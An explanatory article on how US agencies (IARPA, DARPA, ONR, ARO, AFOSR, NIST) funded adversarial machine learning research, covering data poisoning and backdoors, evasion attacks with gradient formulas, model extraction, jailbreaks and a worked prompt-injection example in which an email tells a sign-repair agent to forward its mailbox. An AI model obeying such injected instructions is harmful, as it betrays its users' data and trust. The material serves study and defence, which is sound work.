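# Government Funding of Adversarial Machine Learning Research: IARPA, DARPA, Naval Research and the Early Discovery of Attacks

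## Attacks on machine learning and the agencies that fund their study

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately fool, corrupt or steal from AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, and of how to prevent such attacks. Anyone who can alter that data, or the inputs a system receives later, has some control over what the system does. US defence and intelligence agencies have paid for much of the research since the 2000s. Some of the money went to university researchers as grants, and some to larger contracted projects to build and test defences.

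The field's standard vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards laboratory. In its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025) put the literature since 2021 at more than 11,000 papers. It also noted that many cryptographic algorithms are proven secure under stated conditions, while the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no such proofs. Engineers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work, and the usual way to test it is to attack it, which gives a government that wants defences a reason to fund research on attacks.

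### Poisoning and backdoors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as pictures of stop signs and pictures of speed limit signs. During training, software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary who slips into that set a few pictures of stop signs that have a yellow square on them and are labeled "speed limit sign".

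Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In this case it creates a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The yellow square is the trigger. The trained classifier still identifies ordinary stop signs correctly. But when the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, perhaps months later, a car that relies on the classifier misidentifies it as a speed limit sign.

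The attacker here has to act both on the training data and on the road. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. But someone who supplies the training code or the model itself can plant a backdoor without touching the victim's data.

Some poisoning attacks leave no backdoor. An attacker could mislabel a large share of the pictures to make the classifier bad at everything, which NIST calls an availability attack. The owner will usually notice because accuracy drops. In a targeted attack, the model fails on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance, such as the sign at one junction. A backdoor is harder to notice than a general loss of accuracy because an owner who tests the model on clean pictures sees nothing wrong.

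A backdoor's trigger has to be rare in normal use. If half the stop signs in a city had the yellow square that makes a model misread them, the errors would show up in the first week. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, runs a programme on hidden backdoors called *TrojAI*. On the programme's page, IARPA adds that a trigger can also be something ordinary that is present only when the attacker wants a failure. For example, a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues might have learned to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA also explains why keeping the training data clean gives little protection. Developers now draw on huge public data sets that nobody can realistically police, and many start from a model that someone else published online. A backdoor in that model may survive the retraining.

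### Evasion

An evasion attack leaves training alone. The attacker takes a finished model and changes its inputs, usually by means of adversarial examples: inputs altered on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a picture of a stop sign and $t$ for the answer the attacker wants, here "speed limit sign". One standard version of the attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the pixels that produces the wrong answer:

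$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can calculate how changing each pixel of an image affects the model's error, then adjust all the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The altered image can be so close to the original that a person sees no difference.

The attack also works outdoors. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. To a passer-by, the stickers would look much like the yellow square, which works only because somebody trained the model to respond to it. But the researchers found a sticker pattern that a model would misread even if nobody had tampered with it, so cleaning the training data does not prevent this attack.

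Readers judging a claim about a defence need to consider how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it. These examples often work on the real target too.

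An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. A defence tested only against older, off-the-shelf attacks may appear very strong but fail badly against an adaptive one. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. If the attacker wants stop signs to be read as speed limit signs, and a model misreads 97 of 100 altered signs that way, the rate is 97%. The rate means little without a statement of what the attacker knew and how large a change was allowed.

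### Extraction

Some attackers want to get information out of a model rather than cause mistakes. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to recover details of the model's design or parameters. For example, an attacker could send the sign classifier thousands of pictures, record its answers, and use the pictures and answers to train a copy. The owner loses something of value, and the attacker can use the copy to prepare evasion attacks against the original.

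In training data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce its training data. A related attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the training set. Language models are vulnerable to extraction because they sometimes memorise text word for word. NIST describes researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence and letting the model continue. Larger models are more prone to this. If an intelligence agency trained a model on classified reports, an attacker could extract passages from them.

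### Prompt injection and agents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to work on in the same stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places text where the model will read it alongside instructions from someone more trusted, such as the application's developer, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

In a direct attack, the person typing to the model is the attacker. The most familiar example is a jailbreak, which gets a model to produce output that its developer has tried to block. In an indirect attack, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user.

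Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly, act on its output with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and feed the results back in. Suppose a highway department has an agent that reads emails about damaged signs and files repair orders. Without altering the model or its training data, an attacker could email a complaint about a bent stop sign that includes an instruction to forward the department's mailbox to an outside address. NIST lists attacks roughly like this one that researchers have demonstrated or proposed, including a malicious email that spreads like a computer worm by instructing a model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

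Developers defend against prompt injection by training models to rank some instructions above others, filtering out instructions that arrive from outside, or running a second model to look for injections. These defences help, but NIST concluded that they do not give full protection. It suggested that designers assume injection will sometimes succeed and, for instance, split the work between models with different permissions. In March 2025, NIST considered security research on agents to be still in its early stages.

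The taxonomy has since moved towards agents. It began as an October 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), which NIST wrote with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The newest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102 E2026), by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), is also a draft. NIST published it on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. In the bulletin announcing it, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and defences against them, and pointed to a new index of such attacks. The 2025 edition had indexed attacks under predictive and generative AI only, and covered the security of agents in a short separate section.

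The draft uses "SI" where earlier editions used "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name* notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The draft still covers the same kind of system.

### Who pays

Five US agencies account for the funding described here, and NIST does much of the testing and standard-setting.

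| Agency | Whom it serves | What it usually pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Naval Research (ONR) | Navy and Marine Corps | University research grants, plus some applied research and development |
| Army Research Office (ARO) | Army | Grants for basic research, mostly at universities |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) | Air Force and Space Force | Grants for basic research, mostly at universities |
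| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | The military as a whole | Programmes of fixed length with set goals |
| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | The intelligence agencies | Programmes of fixed length on intelligence problems |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Industry, government and the public, as part of the Commerce Department | Mainly its own staff's work on tests, reference data and standards |

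DARPA and IARPA are easy to confuse, even for specialists. NIST's 2025 taxonomy credits TrojAI to DARPA, although IARPA ran the programme and NIST itself worked on it.

The more important division is between grants and programmes. With a research grant, a professor usually proposes the question, and an official at the agency decides whether it is worth a few years of salaries and equipment. The main product is published papers, and the agency does not rerun the experiments. If something unexpected turns up partway through, the professor can generally pursue it.

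In a programme, a manager at the agency picks a problem, sets goals and a schedule, and publishes a broad agency announcement, which is a US agency's description of a research problem and invitation for proposals. Agencies also use these announcements for grants, but announcements for grants tend to list broad areas of interest. The universities, companies and laboratories that win contracts are called performers. A separate team, which has no stake in making the results look good, measures what they produce.

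TrojAI is an example of the programme model. IARPA briefed possible bidders on 26 February 2019, released the announcement on 2 May and gave them until 25 July, twelve weeks later, to submit proposals. The prime performers were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, NIST, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory handled testing and evaluation. The performers' software underwent a sequestered test, which uses data that the tested teams never see. DARPA's GARD programme, on defences against attackers who adapt, is another example.

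Separate testers are expensive, but they are needed because researchers in this field have tested their own work badly. NIST says that people who propose a defence should try hard to break it, but that this takes a lot of time. As a result, it says, defences often look very strong but soon fail against attacks their inventors had not considered. In one study it cites, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences by designing an adaptive attack for each. Papers also use different assumptions and methods, so their results often can't be compared. A common test on hidden data directly addresses the lack of comparability, but it only partly addresses weak testing, because separate testers can also fail to think of an attack.

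Programmes are poorly suited to finding attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because a manager has to name the problem before the work begins. Grants seem better suited to this, but no independent team has checked the results they produce.

### Lead time

Whether any of this funding provided a warning depends on lead time, the interval between the first public description of an attack and its first known malicious use. If researchers publish the yellow-square attack and police find the first sabotaged sign four years later, the lead time is four years. If criminals use the attack before researchers publish it, the lead time is negative.

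That definition counts only known malicious uses, and the first use may be earlier than the first one on record. A crash caused by a doctored sign might be recorded as driver error, and an intelligence service that has backdoored a rival's model will not announce it. A measured lead time is therefore at best an upper limit on the real one. If an attack has no recorded malicious use, its measured lead time is still growing. Publication can also shorten the interval, because criminals read papers.

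A long lead time helps little unless somebody uses it, and people often confuse three kinds of work. Discovering an attack means showing that it is possible, as the researchers did with the stickers. Building a defence means changing the model, or the process around it, so that the attack fails or does less harm. Detecting an attack in use means noticing, for example, that a car's camera is currently viewing a doctored sign. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A team can demonstrate an attack in a few months, and the problem of defending against it can remain open a decade later.

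"Detection" can mean inspecting a model before deployment or watching for attacks as they happen. TrojAI's detectors do the first. They check a completed model for a backdoor, which makes them a form of defence, but they do not watch for a trigger such as a yellow square on the road. This second kind of detection is hard because, as NIST notes, citing Tramèr, detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the tampering, so a detector offers no easy way around the original problem.

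Operators can still watch for problems and repair a system after an attack succeeds. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI, and said it supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

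## Who paid for the first attack papers: research grants from the Navy, Army and Air Force

Researchers usually end a paper by thanking whoever paid for the work. These acknowledgements are the main public record of who funded the discovery of each attack, but they rarely show what the funding agency wanted in return or whether the researchers would have done the work anyway.

The twelve papers discussed here describe some of the best-known attacks published between 2013 and 2023. They are not a random sample, and they leave out earlier attacks on spam filters, which researchers had been publishing since 2004.

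### Twelve attacks and their funders

Two groups published evasion attacks on neural networks in 2013, and neither credited a US agency. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Removing part of a malicious PDF tends to break it, so their algorithm only made additions, such as extra keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough against the simplest classifiers. The region of Sardinia supported the project, and the Humboldt Foundation in Germany supported one author.

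Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, working with images. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong answer, the minimisation problem given earlier. In one demonstration, they altered correctly classified photographs so that a leading network labelled every one "ostrich". Some of their altered images also fooled networks trained on different data. The researchers worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and named no funder. A year later, three Google researchers published a simpler and faster way to make such images (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*).

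Army funding appears in these papers from 2015. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues changed a few pixels a lot, whereas Goodfellow's method changes every pixel slightly. They credited only the Army Research Laboratory for funding. The Army also partly funded *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), in which Papernot and a slightly different team used Amazon's and Google's online services to train classifiers of handwritten digits, then attacked them without using any knowledge of their internals. They sent each classifier 800 queries, trained a substitute on the answers, and made adversarial examples against the substitute. Amazon's model misclassified 96% of these examples and Google's 89%.

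The Air Force helped pay for an early adaptive attack, which broke a training method called defensive distillation. The method's inventors had reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the older attack failed only because distillation made some numbers inside the network so large that the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel, rounded to zero. They wrote an attack that avoided the rounding, and it succeeded every time.

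Three other teams credited the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research, but no military body. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted models from the online services of Amazon and BigML. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) ran the road-sign sticker experiment described earlier. When they filmed a stickered stop sign from a moving car, the classifier gave their chosen wrong answer in 85% of the sampled frames. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face recognition models. For one tester, 20 poisoned images were enough for a pair of reading glasses to trigger the backdoor every time.

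In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The 2017 version of the paper lists no funder.

The last two papers each credit several military sponsors and NSF. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to poison training data without mislabelling any of it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automatically searches for text strings that jailbreak a language model.

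| Attack | Paper | Year | Funders credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion of malware detectors | Biggio and colleagues | 2013 | Region of Sardinia; Humboldt Foundation |
| Adversarial examples for images | Szegedy and colleagues | 2013 | None named |
| Fast evasion | Goodfellow and colleagues | 2014 | Google employed all the authors |
| Evasion through a few pixels | Papernot and colleagues | 2015 | Army Research Laboratory |
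| Black-box evasion | Papernot and colleagues | 2016 | Army Research Laboratory; ARO; Google |
| Evasion of defensive distillation | Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | AFOSR; Intel; Qualcomm; Cisco; Hewlett Foundation |
| Model extraction | Tramèr and colleagues | 2016 | NSF; Microsoft |
| Stickers on road signs | Eykholt and colleagues | 2017 | NSF; Berkeley DeepDrive; Hewlett and MacArthur foundations; university funds |
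| Backdoor planted by a model's supplier | Gu and colleagues | 2017 | None named |
| Backdoor planted through poisoned data | Chen and colleagues | 2017 | NSF; Berkeley DeepDrive |
| Poisoning with correct labels | Shafahi and colleagues | 2018 | ONR; DARPA; "Department of Defense"; NSF; Sloan Foundation; Xilinx |
| Automated jailbreaks | Zou and colleagues | 2023 | DARPA; Air Force Research Laboratory; ARO; NSF; Center for AI Safety (computing) |

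Five of the twelve papers credit some part of the US military. Three credit NSF but no military body, and the other four credit no US agency. One paper credits ONR, two credit DARPA and none credits IARPA. Four papers credit a company for a gift, grant or fellowship, and Google staff alone wrote another. Only the paper by Biggio and colleagues relies wholly on funders outside the United States.

Military funding is also mostly absent from the earliest papers on each kind of attack. Sardinia and Google have a better claim to having funded the first work on evading neural networks, and the two backdoor papers list either no funders or civilian ones. The armed services tended to fund research that made a known kind of attack work under harder conditions, such as without access to the model's internals or against a defence.

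### How a service grant works

The key person at ONR is the programme officer, a staff technical specialist who oversees a field such as machine learning or computer security. ONR keeps a general broad agency announcement open for long periods. A professor usually contacts the officer first and sends a short white paper. If the officer likes it, the professor submits a full proposal with a budget. The officer weighs its scientific merit and relevance to the Navy, often with help from other reviewers, and recommends it for funding or turns it down. A separate grants official then settles the terms and signs the award. The money goes to the university, and the researchers send regular progress reports and can normally publish what they find.

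The Army and Air Force research offices work in much the same way as the Navy's. All three depend heavily on the judgement of individual officers. An officer who thinks that fooling image classifiers is important can fund research on it without waiting for the agency to design a programme.

All three services also hold competitions for early-career academics. ONR received 220 applications for its 2022 Young Investigator awards and chose 32 winners, according to the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi Receives ONR Young Investigator Award to Advance Reliable AI*. Feizi, a computer scientist at Maryland, received more than $500,000 over three years. He proposed to study how well learning algorithms withstand natural changes, such as shifting weather around a self-driving car, and deliberate attacks.

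The Army's awards can be smaller. Neil Gong of Duke University won $360,000 over three years, according to the Pratt School of Engineering's *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (2021). That is $120,000 a year, probably enough for a doctoral student or two. Gong aimed to build models with mathematical guarantees against adversarial examples and poisoning. One of his approaches adds random noise to the data and takes a vote among several predictions, so that a small malicious change is unlikely to alter the result.

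Both awards were for defences and came after most of the attacks in the table. They show that by the early 2020s the services were paying for work described as adversarial machine learning, but they are weaker evidence of what the services had in mind in 2012 or 2013.

Larger awards go to teams through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). Officers at the three service research offices publish a list of topics, and groups of researchers, usually from several universities, compete to work on them. The agency therefore has more say over the research question than it does with an ordinary grant, but the topics are broad. The PRECISE Center's *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks (ARO MURI)* describes an Army award for machine learning modelled on how children learn. The project covers both tampered images and dust on a camera lens.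 Its three strands are learning concepts that resist adversarial examples, adapting to changing surroundings, and checking how systems behave while they run. A researcher on such a project could reasonably credit it in a paper on almost any weakness of a learned model.

MURI awards helped fund two of the attacks in the table. Carlini and Wagner credited an Air Force award, and Zou and colleagues credited an Army award.

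### Poison Frogs, the attack with naval funding

Shafahi and colleagues, nearly all of them at the University of Maryland, wanted to make a classifier mislabel a specific picture without altering that picture. The university's plain-language account of the work, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), gives the example of face recognition at a security gate. Staff there can ask people to take off their hats and sunglasses, which rules out many evasion attacks, but an attacker might still be able to alter the training data months earlier.

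In most earlier poisoning attacks, the attacker had some control over the labels. The yellow-square attack needs pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit sign", which anyone looking through the data can spot. Shafahi and colleagues wanted poisoned images that would work even if a careful person labelled them correctly. Then an attacker would only have to put the images on the web and wait for somebody's software to collect them.

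Suppose the attacker wants a model to call a certain photograph of a fish a dog. The fish is the target, $t$. The attacker also picks an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base, $b$. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and the last layer but one produces a list of numbers called features, which summarise what the network has picked up. Write $f(x)$ for the features of picture $x$. (In the earlier formula for evasion, $f$ stood for the classifier's final answer.) The poison $p$ is the picture that solves

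$$p = \underset{x}{\arg\min}\; \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the network's features for the poison are close to its features for the fish. The second is small when the poison's pixels are close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. The algorithm starts from the dog photograph and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to the fish's, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards the original photograph. Both terms can be small at once because networks respond to patterns of pixels that people hardly notice, a weakness that evasion attacks also exploit.

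A person labeling the finished poison sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog", but before retraining the network would classify it as a fish. The network's final layer separates dogs from fish by drawing a boundary through the space of features, and the poison lies on the fish side. Retraining corrects this apparent error by shifting the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The real fish has almost the same features as the poison, so it usually ends up on the dog side too, even though its photograph was unaltered and never in the training data.

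Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that someone else has trained and retrains only part of it for a new task. They retrained just the final layer, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus a single poisoned picture. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Koh and Liang's 2017 method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The retrained models gave their wrong answers with a median confidence of 99.6%. Their accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, so an owner who checked overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

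The 100% success rate depends heavily on the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to learn from, so training can fit every picture exactly, including the poison. With far more data, the network might misclassify the poison and leave the boundary where it was. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that transfer learning would not generally allow a perfect rate. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer still asked them to tone down their claims about transfer learning or support them with more evidence.

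The attack was much harder when the researchers retrained every layer. In one test, they failed to make a network classify an aeroplane as a frog using a single poisoned frog image. Retraining changed the network's early layers rather than moving the boundary, so the poison's features looked like those of other frogs again, while the aeroplane's features stayed with those of other aeroplanes.

To stop the network from separating the target from the poisons, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target into each poison, at up to 30% opacity, and used dozens of poisons made from different base images. With 50 poisons, they got a network to label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When they tried to get aeroplanes labelled as frogs, they succeeded with 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of those the network had initially been least sure about. These tests still used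 a small network and started from weights already trained on clean data, which made it easier to attack than one trained from scratch.

Other researchers removed some of these limits fairly quickly. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presented poisons that work on models the attacker can't inspect. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful attack of this type on networks trained from scratch. However, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Capabilities* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) cited evidence that simple changes to the training procedure can stop existing poisons from working. The 2018 success rates show what worked on particular networks at the time, and are a poor guide to how exposed a current system is.

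### Does an acknowledgement show that the funder caused the discovery?

The table does not establish which agencies discovered which attacks. The acknowledgement in Poison Frogs, for example, divides the sponsors among the authors but does not show whose money paid for the idea. ONR, DARPA and the Sloan Foundation supported Tom Goldstein and Ali Shafahi. Christoph Studer, at Cornell, had funding from the chip company Xilinx and five NSF grants. Two more authors credited the "Department of Defense" without naming an office. The acknowledgement lists no funder for W. Ronny Huang, who shares first authorship with Shafahi.

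Both DARPA awards came from schemes created for purposes other than finding attacks. One was Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme on systems that keep learning after their initial training. The other was the Young Faculty Award, which DARPA gives to promising academics early in their careers.

US defence award numbers include the fiscal year in which the agency issued them, so ONR's grant N00014-17-1-2078 dates from 2017, the year before Poison Frogs. The Air Force award behind Carlini and Wagner's attack dates from 2012, and the two Army awards behind Papernot's papers date from fiscal year 2013, which ended in September 2013. The Air Force and Army awards are therefore older than the December 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues that gave adversarial examples their name. The officials who approved these three awards can't have been asking for better adversarial examples against deep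 networks, though they may well have wanted research on computer security.

The gap between award and discovery is wider for automated jailbreaks. The DARPA agreement that Zou and colleagues credited dates from 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT. Agencies can extend an old award and add tasks to it, so the award number only shows when the award began. The Army's MURI grant in the same acknowledgement dates from 2021 and is a closer fit. Still, an agency that supports good researchers for long enough will be credited in their papers, whatever they discover.

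A second reason for caution is that different groups often discovered similar attacks at about the same time. Chen and colleagues described BadNets and several other poisoning papers as concurrent work. Biggio's and Szegedy's groups published their evasion attacks in the same year, on different continents and with no sponsor in common. Koh and Liang had poisoned a network with correctly labelled images before Shafahi and colleagues did it more reliably. If any one funder had not supported this work, researchers would probably have discovered these attacks a little later, perhaps by months.

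Acknowledgements can also give a funder too little credit. Blaine Nelson, who co-wrote the Sardinian paper of 2013, had also co-written a 2006 paper on whether machine learning could be secure, but the 2013 acknowledgements don't mention who funded that earlier work. Even when a paper names no funder, someone paid the researchers' salaries. Funding also crosses borders, which a simple count misses. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) credits Germany's research ministry, its national research foundation and a Bosch foundation, along with an IARPA contract that supported two of its authors. That contract can't have been part of TrojAI, because the paper came out in July 2019, when teams were still submitting their TrojAI proposals.

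Papernot's 2015 attack is probably the strongest case for crediting the military. The Army Research Laboratory is the only sponsor named, and it paid through a research alliance on cyber security, a subject that includes methods of attack. It is reasonable to think this work would have been slower or smaller without the Army. The case is much weaker for Poison Frogs, where ONR was one of many funders, and weaker still for the jailbreak paper.

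None of the twelve papers credits a programme that an agency set up specifically to study attacks on machine learning. The military money came through individual grants, MURI awards, the Army's cyber security alliance and DARPA awards. Where the purpose of this funding can be identified, it was broader or different. Shipp and colleagues, who worked for Army organisations, the National Security Agency and other defence bodies, wrote in 2020 that DARPA and IARPA programmes were leading the way within the defence and intelligence agencies. The programmes they listed, including GARD and TrojAI, were largely meant to make AI systems more trustworthy.

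This is only weak evidence that open-ended money is better than a planned programme at turning up attacks nobody has thought of, because eleven of the twelve papers came out before GARD and TrojAI existed and so could not have credited either. Researchers found most of the main kinds of attack without a dedicated programme, and seven of the twelve papers credit no military money. The count can't show whether a dedicated programme would have found those attacks sooner.

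A better test would compare researchers who won grants with similar researchers who narrowly missed out. ONR turned down 188 applicants for its 2022 Young Investigator awards. If the winners in machine learning later published more new attacks than the runners-up in the same field, that would be much stronger evidence of the Navy's influence than a funding acknowledgment in a paper.

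## DARPA's GARD programme: testing defences against attackers who adapt

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. By then researchers had proposed dozens of defences, but most worked only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted defences that would work against whole classes of attack, with a theory to explain why. In DARPA's launch statement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the programme's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, compared the goal to an immune system, which defeats an infection and remembers it.

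### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's broad agency announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out four years of work in two technical areas. Several teams would develop defences and the theory behind them, and another would build a testbed, software that attacks each defence under set conditions and scores the result.

DARPA barred any organisation that won a defence contract from also working on the testbed. A separate government evaluator would design and run the test scenarios. Teams building practical defences had to protect image models and either audio or video models. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world, where an attacker might, for example, put stickers on a street sign.

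DARPA's two main scores compare a model's accuracy in four situations. Write $N$ for its accuracy when nobody attacks, $P$ for its accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ for its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ for its accuracy under attack with the new GARD defence. Then

$$\text{figure of merit}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{improvement over baseline}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

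The figure of merit is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. Suppose a model is normally right 90% of the time, and an attack cuts this to 10%. If the new defence raises accuracy to 50%, the figure of merit is 40/80, or 0.5. If an older defence raises it to 30%, the improvement over baseline is 40/20, or 2.

| Goals (figure of merit / improvement over baseline) | Phase 1, 12 months | Phase 2, 18 months | Phase 3, 18 months |
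| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The last goal for sound and video is odd, because even a defence that restored all the lost accuracy could score above 100 only if the older defence restored less than 1% of it. A team's chance of meeting it therefore depended partly on how bad the existing defences were. DARPA does not appear to have published the teams' scores against any of these goals.

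Bruce Draper took over as GARD's manager shortly before the work began. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode, he said that the programme had about 15 partners and that universities did most of the research. Intel was the prime contractor for a team with Georgia Tech. The team worked on object detectors, models that find and label the objects in a picture, and tried to make them check whether their detections are consistent across space, time and meaning. Such a detector might, for example, treat a car as suspect if it appears in one frame of a video and is gone in the next.

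Tom Goldstein, who co-wrote Poison Frogs, led another team. According to the University of Maryland's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*, his four-year project covered both evasion and poisoning, and aimed in part to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed. GARD also funded researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the programme's testing tools and teaching material.

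### The projected gradient attack

Researchers usually test a defence against evasion by running a gradient attack on it. The version they call projected gradient descent repeats one step many times:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\big)$$

The earlier formula for evasion looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Here the attacker fixes a limit on the change in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it. The terms are:

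- $x$ is the current version of the picture, and $y$ is its correct label. The attack starts from a random point close to the original picture.
- $L(x,y)$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model gets the picture wrong.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. It has one entry for each pixel value, which gives how quickly the loss rises as that value increases.
- $\operatorname{sign}$ replaces each entry with +1 or −1, so that only its direction matters.
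- $\alpha$ is the step size, the distance each pixel value moves in one step.
- $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel value that has gone past the limit back to it.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. A pixel that starts at 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps. Another step in the same direction would take it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back to 0.53. The attacker recalculates the gradient at every step because it changes as the picture changes.

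A much simpler model shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each one by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is below zero and "speed limit sign" if it is above. To push the total up, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.001, but they all push in the same direction:

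$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

The changes move a stop sign's total from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. If the same changes had random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03 ($\sqrt{1{,}000}\times 0.001$). This is why a model can handle random camera noise well and still be easy to attack.

More inputs make the problem worse. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has about 150,000 input values, and with weights of the same size the attack would move the total by about 150. For small changes, a deep network often behaves enough like a simple sum for the attack to work. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014.

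### Why defences fail against adaptive attacks

A gradient attack needs a useful gradient, and many defences have appeared strong only because they spoil it. Defensive distillation did this by accident. Defences that clean up each picture before it reaches the model, for instance by compressing it, can do it too. Compression rounds values, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves a rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero or undefined. The attack then fails, even though the model may be as easy to fool as before.

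Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other partially. To attack a clean-up defence, the attacker runs the clean-up normally to get the model's answer, but calculates the gradient as if the clean-up had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many steps because a cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original. If a defence makes random changes to the picture, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

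Adversarial training held up best. Developers run the projected gradient attack during training and teach the model the correct labels for the altered pictures. A model trained this way still classified 47% of a standard set of small images correctly under attack. In its announcement, DARPA called the approach promising and cited it as an example of a baseline for GARD teams to beat. But adversarial training is slow, and it protects only against the kind of change used in training.

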